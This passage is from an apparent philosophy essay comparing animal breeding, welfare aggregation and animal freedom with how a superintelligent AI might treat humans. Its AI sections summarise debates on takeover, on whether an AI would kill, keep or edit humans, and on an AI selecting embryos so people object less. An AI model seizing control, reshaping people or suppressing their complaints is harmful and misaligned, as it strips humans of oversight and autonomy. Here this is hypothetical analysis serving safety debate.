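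The argument also covers little of the meat people eat. Zangwill excludes animals whose lives are not good overall, and suggests that at least about 5% of meat comes from animals raised in decent conditions. He accepts that the argument may not cover factory-farmed animals, which would exclude most chickens.

Zangwill considers whether his reasoning would also permit breeding and eating people. He thinks that human rationality gives people special rights, and adds that no group of humans owes its existence to being eaten. The second point is true now but would no longer hold if an AI began breeding people for its own purposes. Only those special rights would then protect people, and the AI might not recognize them.

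Even where using animals is acceptable, markets may not produce the right number of them. The economists Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) combined models of food production with ethical rules based on both the number of animals and how well they live. They found that unregulated farming produces too many animals, and that the right balance requires legal protections for farm animals. A likely reason is that farmers can often save money by giving each animal less, while the harm falls on the animals.

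### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, the milder farm is better than the wild flock, even though each farm bird's life is barely better than nothing. Parfit called the human version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. He originally wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even if its members had lives only just worth living.

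Giving up the total view is not enough to escape, because another argument reaches the same place in small steps:

1. Start with 1,000 birds at a welfare of 10.
2. Add 1,000 birds at 6, leaving the original birds unaffected. Adding worthwhile lives that harm nobody does not seem to make things worse.
3. Compare the result with 2,000 birds who are all at 8.5. This seems better, since the average rises from 8 to 8.5 and the birds are more equal.
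4. The 2,000 birds at 8.5 must therefore be better than the original 1,000 at 10.

Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by 15%. After fourteen rounds there are about 16 million birds with a welfare of roughly 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument assumes any two populations can be compared. The argument also assumes that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is no worse than a third, the first is better than the third.

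The average view blocks the argument at step 2, but it has worse problems. Adding one bird in agony, at −100, to the original flock lowers the average from 10 to 9.89. Adding 100 birds with good lives, at 8, lowers it to 9.82, so on the average view, adding the bird in agony is better. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view also implies that a world whose only inhabitant is being tortured would be improved by adding a million people who are tortured very slightly less.

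A critical level of 2 has a similar result. Adding a million birds whose lives are worth living, each at welfare level 1, lowers the score by a million. Adding 1,000 tortured birds, each at −100, lowers it by only 102,000, so the rule ranks this addition as better.

Variable-value views try to combine the strengths of the total and average views by giving each additional life less weight as the population grows. They multiply average welfare, Q, by f(N), a function of population size that rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling. With f(N) = 1,000N ÷ (1,000 + N), the wild flock scores 5,000 and the milder farm about 999. But in very large populations, these views behave much like the average view and share its problems. If only good lives lose weight, a world with a billion happy people and one miserable person can go from good to bad just by growing in the same proportions.

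Critical-range views replace the critical level with a band, say from 0 to 2, and hold that adding a life with welfare in that band makes the world neither better nor worse. They avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. But the milder farm's birds all fall within the band, so these views cannot rank the wild flock above the farm either. A more drastic response is to deny that an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for particular people. Parfit (2016) objects that a world full of suffering would then be no worse than a different world full of very good lives, which he calls another Repugnant Conclusion.

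Several mathematical proofs show that no rule for adding up welfare can satisfy every principle that people find attractive. This helps explain why some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. They suspect that people who find it repugnant are picturing miserable lives, when a life barely worth living is still good for the person who has it. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 researchers, argues that a theory need not avoid the conclusion to be worth taking seriously. That seems sensible, given how bad the alternatives are, though the signatories disagree about whether the conclusion is true.

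The problem is less hypothetical for chickens than for people. If broilers' welfare is slightly above zero, the chicken industry is probably the closest thing on Earth to Parfit's enormous population. But the industry is, on the total view, one of the worst things humans have ever done if that welfare is even slightly negative.

### Humans under AI, by each rule

Suppose a free civilization has 10 billion people, each with 100 units of enjoyment and 20 of suffering over a lifetime. An AI could instead keep 5 trillion people in small, dull, painless lives, each with a net welfare of 1. Total welfare is 800 billion in the free civilization and 5 trillion in the managed one, so the managed one is better on the total view. The free civilization is better on the average view, and on critical-level views that set the level above about 0.84.

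Views that emphasize suffering do not necessarily favor the free civilization. If each managed person has 1.02 units of enjoyment and 0.02 of suffering, the managed population still ranks far higher when suffering counts double. It also ranks higher on the suffering-only rule, because it contains 100 billion units of suffering and the free civilization contains 200 billion. If the managed people were instead like the birds on the milder farm, with 10 units of enjoyment and 9 of suffering, both rules would favor the free civilization by a wide margin. A life "barely worth living" can contain almost no feeling, or great pleasures that just outweigh great pains.

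On the simplest person-affecting view, neither future is better for people not yet born, because different people would be born in each. The choice would depend on what happened to those already alive. If the AI had to take their homes or cut their lives short to make room for trillions of others, the newcomers' happiness could not justify it.

None of these formulas gives freedom any weight of its own. If the AI kept 10 billion people at a welfare of 81 instead of 80, that future would rank above the free civilization on both the total and average views.

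Extinction is better than a large miserable population on most of the rules. Five trillion people with a welfare of −1 each have a total welfare of −5 trillion, and 8 billion living people are unlikely to lose nearly that much by dying early. Person-affecting views with the asymmetry also favor extinction, unless the loss to people now alive outweighs the misery. Without the asymmetry, they give no reason to prevent the misery of people who would not otherwise exist. The average view can wrongly favor the miserable population if it counts everyone who has ever lived, because adding trillions of miserable people would raise the average if past lives had been even worse.

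The rules disagree more when a future contains both good and terrible lives. Suppose the AI tortured a billion people, at −100 each, and kept the 5 trillion others at 1. Total welfare would still be 4.9 trillion, about six times that of the free civilization. But extinction would be better than this future on the suffering-only rule, and also on an asymmetric person-affecting view if it happened without cutting short the lives of people already alive. Extinction would also be better on a critical-level view with a level of 2, even if the AI tortured nobody and all 5 trillion people were glad to be alive.

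## Altering animals, or humans, to suit their keeper

The rules for adding up welfare take each animal's welfare as given, but whoever controls an animal's breeding can change it. If hens suffer in crowded sheds, farmers can give them more room, or breeders can produce hens that mind crowding less. Either could raise welfare, and the second might be cheaper. Most people find the second option repugnant, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it.

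### What breeding did to the broiler

Chickens changed slowly for most of their history with humans. Bennett and colleagues compared the widths of 486 leg bones from 74 archaeological sites in London. The city's chickens were about the size of red junglefowl until the fourteenth century, grew larger between 1340 and 1650, and then stayed about the same size until 1900.

Chickens changed rapidly after the early 1950s, when an American program called Chicken of Tomorrow encouraged breeders to produce meatier birds. A modern broiler weighs four to five times as much as one from a 1957 breed. At five weeks, its leg bones are about twice as long and three times as wide as a young junglefowl's, but they have not fully hardened. Its heart and lungs are small for its body. Many broilers are lame because they have tibial dyschondroplasia, in which part of the shinbone fails to harden. Archaeologists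 have never reported the condition in chicken remains.

Breeders harmed welfare as a side effect of selecting for growth, but they can also select for welfare. Lohmann Breeders' *Improvement of welfare in BROILERS and TURKEYS*, an industry source, describes a fast-growing strain in which 26 years of selection cut leg defects from about 30% to under 10%. Hardly anyone objects to this, even though it changes the bird and not the shed. But sound legs let a bird do more, whereas the proposals that trouble people would produce animals that can do less.

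### The blind chicken problem

Hens in large flocks often pull out each other's feathers and sometimes peck each other to death. In 1985 A. Ali and K. M. Cheng studied a line of hens blinded by a natural mutation. Between 20 and 28 weeks of age, the blind hens did not attack each other in this way. They also laid more eggs and ate less than sighted hens. Ali and Cheng thought the mutation was worth exploring for caged flocks.

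No egg company adopted the idea, but philosophers discussed it. Paul Thompson, who works on the ethics of farming, named it the blind chicken problem in 2008. If only each hen's welfare matters, breeding blind hens for crowded sheds seems humane, yet Thompson observed that almost everyone finds the idea horrendous.

Later experiments suggest that it would not be humane. For *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) raised 24 blind and 24 sighted chicks in pens of six. Chickens normally stay close together and do the same thing at the same time, and the blind chicks did less of both. They also weighed less, and some walked in circles or pecked at the air. They seemed calmer than sighted chicks when the researchers separated them from their companions, but they may have had less to react to because they had never seen those companions.

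*The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment in which nearly 30% of chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. Blind chicks have trouble learning to find food. Adult hens blind from hatching spent 8% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21% for sighted hens, so they probably missed some of the pleasure of exploring. In *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch*, Hocking, Haldane and colleagues (2015) likewise found that chicks depend on sight to develop normal feeding behavior.

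Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blind hens probably have worse lives than sighted ones. They suspect that the blind hens in the 1985 study looked well off only because the sighted hens beside them were pecking each other so badly. This seems likely, but it does not quite settle whether blindness makes crowding easier to bear. Collins and colleagues did not test that, because they gave each chick at least a quarter of a square meter. Their chicks also had a different mutation from the 1985 hens, which may have caused problems besides blindness.

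### Livestock that suffer less from pain

Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, proposes a more direct alteration, which is to remove the affective side of pain and keep the sensory side. The sensory side includes the pain's location and intensity, and the affective side is how much one minds it. People with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the front of the brain, say they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. An animal with only the sensory side would still flinch from a hot surface but would not suffer from the burn.

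Shriver points to two experiments on mice. Feng Wei and colleagues (2002) removed two enzymes that help connections in the anterior cingulate grow stronger after an injury. The altered mice reacted normally to heat. But when the researchers injected a paw with formalin, an irritant, the mice licked it much less over the next few hours than normal mice did. Injecting the anterior cingulate with a chemical that made up for the missing enzymes restored the licking.

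In the other experiment, Zhou-Feng Chen and colleagues (2008) removed a small protein called P311. Unlike normal mice, the altered mice did not learn to avoid a place where they had been injected with formalin, although they still reacted normally to heat and pressure.

These results are promising but ambiguous. A mouse has to remember what happened in a place to avoid it, so the altered mice may have minded the pain but failed to learn from it. Shriver acknowledges that the test partly measures learning and that the effects might not carry over to farm animals.

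Shriver argues for using such animals on practical grounds. Factory farms cause a great deal of needless suffering, and too few people will give up meat to end it. If people would accept meat from animals that suffer less, farmers should switch to those animals. He would rather people stopped eating factory-farmed meat, and he would also prefer meat grown from cells, which would remove any doubt about whether an animal had suffered.

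Shriver notes elsewhere that the proposal would do nothing for chickens, because only mammals have the brain structures involved. Lame broilers choose feed containing a painkiller, so birds do seem to mind pain, but engineers would have to find out how pain works in a bird's brain. Altered pigs and cattle might still suffer from fear, hunger and boredom. Shriver also worries that people would handle them more roughly, which could leave the animals worse off if the alteration worked less well than people believed.

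Some of the strongest opposition to developing pain-free laboratory animals comes from people who care most about animal suffering. In a survey described by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, vegetarians and members of the animal protection community strongly opposed the idea, perhaps because they thought such animals would make experiments easier to justify.

### Why people object

Many people feel that an altered animal has lost something, whether or not it notices. The veterinary scientist John Webster appeals to an animal's *telos*, or essential nature, such as "the pigness of a pig". Sandøe and colleagues reply that a hen bred to be blind never had any sight to lose, and that her nature is that of a blind hen. Bernard Rollin, the philosopher Webster seems to be drawing on, wrote that "telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it", and he did not object to changing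 an animal's nature if this made it happier.

Suppose nesting gives a hen 5 units of pleasure and being unable to nest causes her 5 units of distress. A farmer could give her a nest, or a breeder could produce a hen with no urge to build one. Whether the hen without the urge has lost anything depends on the account of welfare.

| | Normal hen, bare cage | Normal hen, cage with nest | Hen with no urge, bare cage |
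|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus distress | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Frustrated wants | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nests built | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On a hedonist account, altering the hen does half as much for her welfare as giving her a nest. On a preference account that counts only frustrated wants, the two are equally good. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that this may make preference accounts less plausible. On an objective-list account that includes nesting, altering her does nothing for her welfare.

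Altering the hen looks best when the only alternative is a normal hen in a bare cage. Sandøe and colleagues point out that someone who cares only about welfare can still oppose blind hens if adopting them would keep farmers from finding something better. This seems to be the strongest practical objection, but it fails if farmers wouldn't find anything better anyway.

The altered animal's contentment may also be poor evidence of how well its life is going. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a lack of options has shaped it, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. However, Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, cites growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Dismissing those ratings as merely adaptive would be insulting and probably mistaken.

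Adaptation alone therefore does not show that contentment is hollow. Who brought about the adaptation, and why, seems to matter more. Someone who learns to enjoy life after going blind has adapted for her own sake, whereas a breeder might remove a hen's urge to nest to save the cost of nests. In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), breeders have produced a cow-like animal that wants to be eaten, and it recommends cuts of itself to the diners. One diner is revolted, even though the animal gets what it wants.

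It is also unclear whom the breeder has wronged. A farmer who blinded a sighted hen would plainly harm her. Clare Palmer, the critic of the domestication contract, argued in 2011 that breeding is different, because a hen bred to be blind could never have been sighted; a different mating would have produced a different hen. This is the same puzzle as that of the woman who could wait three months to conceive. Palmer's argument also means the breeder can't defend the practice by saying that the blind hen is better off than she would otherwise have been. Judging either choice to be better requires comparing whole flocks, including birds that never exist.

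Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault lies in the breeder's character, in vices such as arrogance and coldness. Palmer replied that someone could do the same work with humility and compassion. Each seems right about some people. It is fair to call a company cold if it crowds its hens and then alters them to suit the crowding, but less fair to say this of a researcher who alters them because she expects the crowding to continue anyway.

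### A trillionth of an AI's resources

A superintelligence that cared slightly about humans could also choose between improving their conditions and changing the humans themselves. In a 2023 online exchange, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated what such an AI would do.

Christiano used "kindness" to mean a willingness to use at least a small share of one's resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. He argued that people are somewhat kind in this sense, since they kill cows for a purpose but not for arbitrarily small gains. He thought humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. He took Soares and Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He thought this was overconfident because humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed,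 are at least a million times kinder than that. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for appearing kind.

A trillionth of the Sun's output is roughly 20 times as much energy as humanity now uses. An AI that left Earth all its sunlight would give up about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and a far smaller share of its resources if it controlled many stars.

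Soares agreed that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in exactly the right way. But he thought most ways of caring would go wrong. An AI that simply granted wishes might leave only the most careful people alive and well. It is also unclear how an AI should satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether that would include making the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in the required sense. If five dollars could satisfy the preferences of all fish, he might pay it, but he would rather spend it helping fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship.

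The history of pets gives Soares some support. People are fond of bulldogs but have bred them to have such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

Christiano replied that people would normally try something else if they found that the creatures they were trying to help hated the help. In practice, respecting others' preferences often means letting them run their own affairs. This is a good reply for creatures that can explain what they want, which includes humans but not bulldogs, provided the stronger party listens. Soares answered that people might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

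Dogs may have come about in a similar way, from wolves that lingered near campfires for scraps. In a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) asks where AI's campfires are and who is choosing to sit beside them.

By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat toward the view that an AI with random values would keep humans alive and "warp them in some direction it prefers". The only figure he gave was a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, a small concession that still makes altering humans a possible outcome alongside extinction. Christiano was not optimistic either, since he thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

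One commenter thought Soares was too quick to expect extinction, because the wish not to die out is so simple and deep that almost any AI attending to human preferences should notice it. The commenter added that people often work hard to protect endangered species while doing almost nothing about what the individual animals want. An AI that cared about humans in this way would keep the human species going, but individual people could be miserable or much altered.

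In a later discussion, another commenter pointed out that people spend far more on defying animals' preferences than on satisfying them. This seems a serious problem for anyone who takes comfort from Christiano's argument. Humans may well spend more than a millionth of their resources on being kind to animals, but they also keep 27 billion chickens, which suggests that a little kindness protects a weaker species only when no stronger motive conflicts with it.

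### Edited humans

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument through an analogy with nature in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many people want to preserve the natural world, but they would probably change parts of it if they could, because they also want other things, such as less suffering. They might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give an anesthetic to animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would also have other preferences, and would probably alter humans to suit those preferences.

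Even a wish for "free people getting what they want" could have strange results. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Another lets people change but steers them toward its own odd tastes, and a third counts all life forms as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, since they think AI most likely would not preserve humans at all.

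Their comparison with nature is less gloomy than they suggest. An anesthetic would greatly help the animal that the larvae are eating. Edits by someone who cares how a creature feels may well help it, but edits for other purposes may harm it, as they did broilers. The argument therefore depends on what else the AI wants. It does show that an AI that kept us would not necessarily keep us as we are.

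Much of the debate since then has been about whether humans would survive at all. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore stop an AI from killing them as a side effect of building over the Earth, though Greenblatt thinks it would do little to prevent deaths from other causes. Levin, replying in 2026, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back as factories spread.

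In a discussion of "slight caring", a commenter objected that if tiny motives matter, so do tiny "weird" preferences about what to do with the Earth. Greenblatt said that he had taken these into account. He also thought the relevant kind of kindness fairly natural, since even rather utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The objection seems stronger for altering humans than for killing them. If sparing humans takes few resources, altering them probably does too, so a slight preference about what humans should be like could be enough to lead to it.

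The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to the book in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He accepts that if an AI had slightly wrong long-term goals and pursued them as hard as possible, the resulting world would be nearly worthless to humans. But he argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power, not one whose goals are exactly right, and that an AI with quite alien motives could meet that standard. An image classifier can likewise be reliable in practice even though it misclassifies odd images that would not fool a person.

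Carlsmith also thinks AI motives may be more human-like than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because today's systems learn concepts such as honesty early from human writing. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than humans to reject power if their motives are alien. His main argument is about keeping AI from gaining the power to edit humanity, and it gives little reassurance about an AI that already has that power.

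Some people doubt that editing would be so bad. *Are we the Wolves now?* (2025), a forum post about AI-controlled human breeding, suggests that people bred this way might suffer only a fraction as much as people do now. It treats the objection that they would be like pets or livestock as emotionally appealing but harder to defend logically. Measured by average welfare, such people could do very well, just as hens with no urge to nest do better in a bare cage than hens that have the urge.

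One reason to distrust such edits is that good care seems to depend on complaints. A commenter on the Christiano and Soares debate argued that people learned over many generations to care for each other well because those who received bad care could push back. Chickens cannot push back, which may help explain why breeders changed them so much. Humans could complain to an AI at first, but an AI that edited humans could also change how much they complained.

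An AI might not need to alter anyone already alive. If it only chose which embryos developed, then by Palmer's argument it would not wrong any of the resulting people, because they would not have existed without its choice. It could select embryos so that each generation was slightly happier and less inclined to object than the last.

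## Freedom and autonomy in animals

A hen with no urge to nest may be content in a bare cage, which counts toward her welfare, but she is less free because she cannot leave it.

People use the word "freedom" for at least four things:

- Absence of confinement means that no cage, fence or tether holds the animal in.
- Real options are the things an animal can actually do, given its body, its surroundings and the other animals nearby.
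- Control is the extent to which an animal's own choices determine what happens to it.
- Territorial self-rule belongs to groups. A group has it when it lives in its own way on its own land and outsiders do not run its affairs.

An animal can have one of these and lack another. *Release From Captivity Allows African Savannah Elephant Movement Patterns to Converge* describes elephants once used for tourist rides at an African reserve. Keepers herded them out of their night pens each morning, let them forage and mix with wild elephants, and returned them to the pens every evening. During the day they had many of a wild elephant's options, but they had no control over when they left the pens or returned. A zoo monkey with a light switch, by contrast, is confined and has few options but controls one part of its surroundings.

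*Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (Schmidt, 2015) describes Tommy, a dog who lived on a street in Santiago, Chile. A family fed him, but he came and went as he liked, barked at passing cars and visited the neighbors. He was unconfined and had many options and a good deal of control, but he had no territorial self-rule, because people owned the street and made its rules.

Wild animals are also less free than they look. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, quote the zoo biologist Heini Hediger, who wrote that "the free animal does not live in freedom". Neighbors defend their territories, predators make some places too dangerous to use, and searching for food takes up much of the day. Stronger males prevent many others from ever mating. Browning and Veit therefore treat freedom as a matter of degree. Good zoos tend to provide more freedom *from* hunger, disease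 and predators than the wild does, but less freedom *to* choose where to go and whom to live with.

They add that it makes no difference to an animal's welfare whether a keeper or a river blocks its way. This seems right, but the difference matters for domination in Pettit's sense, because only the keeper has power over the animal and can decide whether to use it.

### Cochrane's case against a separate interest in freedom

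Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that freedom is good for most animals only because of what it brings them. He starts from the idea that something is in an individual's interest if it makes life go better for that individual. He thinks freedom does this for humans even when they do not miss it. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank is happy and does not know that his friends and wife are actors in a television program about him. Cochrane also imagines a slave who was raised to want only to serve a kind master, and who gets what she wants. Yet most people think both would be better off free.

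Cochrane argues that humans can form, revise and act on their own idea of a good life, but cannot do so while someone else runs their lives. Most animals have desires but show no sign of reflecting on them. A well-treated pet dog can still pursue its desires for food, company and exercise, whereas a well-treated slave cannot choose how to live. Breeding and raising a child to be a champion gymnast harms her even if her trainers are kind, but a show-jumping horse is harmed only if it suffers.

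A hen in a cramped cage still has a strong interest in getting out, because the cage makes her suffer. But a keeper who ends the suffering also ends the harm, so Cochrane favors regulating the use of animals over abolishing it. He makes an exception for great apes, whales and dolphins. Nobody knows whether they can reflect on their desires, so he thinks the law should assume that confining them harms them.

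Some philosophers, including Paul Taylor and Martha Nussbaum, link an animal's good to living as its kind naturally lives. Cochrane persuasively replies that fighting over mates is natural for stags, but a stag that loses and is terribly wounded is no better off for having behaved like a stag. His argument also applies to babies and to people with severe mental disabilities, which is a more awkward problem. Cochrane accepts this, and observes that nobody thinks a diaper violates a baby's interests. He adds that such people keep all their other interests, including the interest in not suffering.

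Browning and Veit take a position close to Cochrane's. They discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, in which a zoo animal has exactly the quality of life it would have had in the wild. Jamieson expects most people to say that the animal should still be free. Browning and Veit reply that people may value wildness for their own ethical or aesthetic reasons, which would not show that freedom is good for the animal.

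### Schmidt's reply

Schmidt leaves open whether freedom is good for animals in itself. He disputes the assumption that if freedom is only a means to other goods, keepers can supply those goods directly and disregard freedom.

He borrows an idea from the political philosopher Ian Carter, who says that freedom has "non-specific" value when its worth does not come down to the worth of particular options. Schmidt gives three reasons to think that it has such value for animals:

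- Animals' needs change, so an option that a piglet ignores may matter to it as a grown pig.
- Keepers often do not know what an animal wants, and they cannot ask.
- Lacking control can itself harm an animal.

This argument depends largely on keepers not knowing what each animal prefers. Suppose that on a hot afternoon 70 hens in a flock of 100 would rather be in the barn and 30 outside. A farmer who knows what most of the hens prefer and shuts them all in makes the wrong choice for 30 of them. Leaving the door open lets all 100 go where they prefer, even if the farmer knows nothing about their preferences.

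Schmidt also argues that animals' limited understanding is a reason to give them more freedom. An animal in a crate may be more frightened than a person on a packed train, because the person knows why the train is crowded and that the ride will end. He concludes that there should be a presumption in favor of animal freedom, which other considerations can outweigh. This presumption would rule out factory farms, greyhound racing and keeping horses in stables, but not living with a dog, especially one with as much freedom as Tommy.

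The argument seems sound for the keepers that animals have now. It would weaken as a keeper learned more, because someone who could tell which hens wanted to be outside could sort the flock correctly and lock the door. The argument would then depend mostly on the harm caused by a lack of control. This matters when applying the argument to AI, because a superintelligence might know much more about what people want than a farmer knows about what hens want.

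Other critics hold that freedom matters to animals beyond its effects. Valéry Giroux, in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, argues that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty, which a right to be free should protect. John Hadley's *Liberty and valuing sentient life* tries to derive an interest in liberty from how ordinary people value animals' lives. Pepper, in *Free as a Bird?*, thinks that judging farms, zoos and pet-keeping only by their effects on welfare leaves something out, and Canavan, in *Interspecies Freedom*, counts the domination of animals as itself a form of unfreedom.

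No experiment could settle whether a contented dog with a kind owner is missing something, but experiments can test Schmidt's narrower claim that having control is good for animals even when they would get the same food and shelter without it.

### Working for food they could have free

In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen reported that rats with a full dish of food still pressed a lever for more of the same food. Researchers call this contrafreeloading, and they have since seen it in many species, including pigeons, starlings and bears. Domestic cats are an exception. When Mikel Delgado and colleagues (2021) offered cats a tray of food and a food puzzle, the cats ate mostly from the tray.

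Chickens also work for food when free food is available, but less than their wild relatives do. Christina Lindqvist and colleagues (2002) let red junglefowl and White Leghorn hens choose between loose food and food mixed with wood shavings. The junglefowl took a larger share of their food from the shavings, and both did less of this extra work when hungry. Selection for egg production may have left hens with less interest in searching for food.

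Contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food even though the same food is freely available, may show that they value control over how they get it. But they may also simply enjoy foraging, or be learning where to find food in case the free supply runs out. Browning and Veit therefore call it only a potential example of animals valuing control. They report a more suggestive result from monkeys with access to a light switch. The monkeys turned the light up when it was low and down when it was high, so they seemed to care more about changing it than about either level.

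The best evidence comes from experiments that give two animals the same treatment and let only one control it. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier (1967) gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, which one dog in each pair could end for both by pressing a panel. Dogs that had this control later learned readily to escape shocks in a different apparatus, while many of the dogs that had lacked it lay down and endured the shocks. In 2016 Maier and Seligman revised their explanation. They now think that passivity is the default response to long-lasting stress and that animals learn to overcome it by having control.

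The same holds for pleasant things. Susan Mineka and colleagues (1986) raised infant rhesus monkeys in two matched groups. Monkeys in one group worked levers and chains to get food, water and treats. Monkeys in the other received the same items at the same times, whatever they did. The monkeys with control were later less afraid of a mechanical toy and explored a new room more.

These results support Schmidt, because control made a difference even though the goods were identical. They don't refute Cochrane, since the difference was less fear and helplessness, which are parts of welfare. They also show that animals can have control without leaving captivity. Browning and Veit mention zoo elephants that can turn on their own showers, and zoo training that lets an animal refuse a medical examination.

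### How long animals live in zoos

Lifespan is a cruder way to compare confined and unconfined animals. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 female elephants in European zoos with elephants in Africa and Asia. African elephants born in zoos lived a median of 16.9 years, compared with 56 years in Kenya's Amboseli National Park excluding deaths caused by people, or 35.9 years including them. Asian elephants born in zoos lived a median of 18.9 years, compared with 41.7 years for captive-born elephants working in Myanmar's logging industry.

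The logging elephants in the Asian result are captives too, although the result is often taken as evidence for freedom. Handlers tame them at about age four, and *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* finds that the risk of death between the ages of three and four rises by 55% for males and 66% for females. Wild elephants in Amboseli show no such peak. Logging elephants typically forage in the forest at night, so they have more space, variety and contact with other elephants than zoo elephants do. The gap between logging and zoo elephants may therefore reflect a difference in options, but living without human control can't explain it.

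Events early in life also matter. Asian elephants that zoos imported from the wild, at a median age of about 3.4 years, survived better as adults than those born in zoos, although both groups spent their adult lives in zoos. Clubb and colleagues suspected stress or obesity as the cause. Their longer manuscript, *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, reports that zoo-born Asian calves were heavier and fatter than calves born in logging camps.

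Zoos objected that much of the data was old. Scherer, Bingaman Lackey and colleagues (2022), in *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, found that adult survival had improved in both species since 1910. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026), which runs two zoos, then led a study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants worldwide. Life expectancy was up to 21% higher for females and up to 44% higher for males in 1992–2024 than in 1960–1992. Survival in zoos now matched or exceeded survival in Amboseli and Samburu, both in Kenya, and in Myanmar's logging camps. Species360, which keeps the zoo records, credits larger enclosures, sand floors and better veterinary care, among other changes (*ZIMS in Research*).

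The campaign group Born Free, which wants to end elephant-keeping in British zoos, disputes what this means. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis argues that "adequacy is not the same as freedom" and points out that the African comparison includes elephants killed by people, and that Samburu's elephants have unusually low survival rates. In the later period, infant survival was still lower in zoos for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. Lewis also cites a 2021 report that found foot problems in 74% of elephants in British zoos and repetitive, apparently purposeless behavior in a third.

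Survival figures that include deaths caused by people test whether an elephant is now more likely to survive in a zoo than in an actual park, and the 2026 comparison suggests that it often is. Testing whether zoo life is as healthy as wild life would be if people left elephants alone requires excluding those deaths. Clubb and colleagues' figures suggested that zoo life was less healthy, and the 2026 comparison does not overturn that.

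Elephants are also unusual because most of the mammal species studied live longer in zoos. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. Longevity, defined as the age by which 90% of the animals alive at one year old had died, was higher in zoos for 84% of species. Species with a fast pace of life and short lives in the wild gained most, because zoos protect them from predators, disease and competition. Long-lived species gained less, and some had slightly shorter lives in zoos. The method requires groups in which nearly every animal has died, so the results for long-lived species reflect older zoo conditions.

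Even dolphins, which Cochrane would protect from confinement as a precaution, now live longer in captivity than in the wild. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* reports that captive females of four species, including the bottlenose dolphin, have life expectancies 1.65 to 3.55 times those of wild females.

A longer life isn't always a healthier or happier one. Every carnivore species that Tidière and colleagues studied lived longer in zoos, but carnivores are also especially prone to abnormal behavior there. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that male penguins lived a median of 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. Yet chemical marks on the zoo birds' DNA made them look between 2.6 and 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same age. The researchers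 compare the zoo penguins to people with plenty of food and little exercise.

None of this isolates the effect of freedom. Zoos change an animal's diet, medical care, company and exposure to predators as well as confining it, so we cannot infer from a long life in a zoo that freedom is worthless to the animal, or from a short one that confinement killed it.

### Measuring freedom in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure how much an agent can affect its own future. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its later situation:

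empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later situation), over all ways of choosing actions

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the later situation. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Klyubin and colleagues described the later situation through the agent's sensors, so two places count as different only if the agent can tell them apart.

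In a perfectly predictable world, the formula becomes much simpler:

empowerment = log₂(number of different situations the agent can reach)

Suppose the ground consists of squares that a hen can tell apart, and at each step she can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. A caged hen has four squares, arranged two by two, while a loose hen in a large field can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps.

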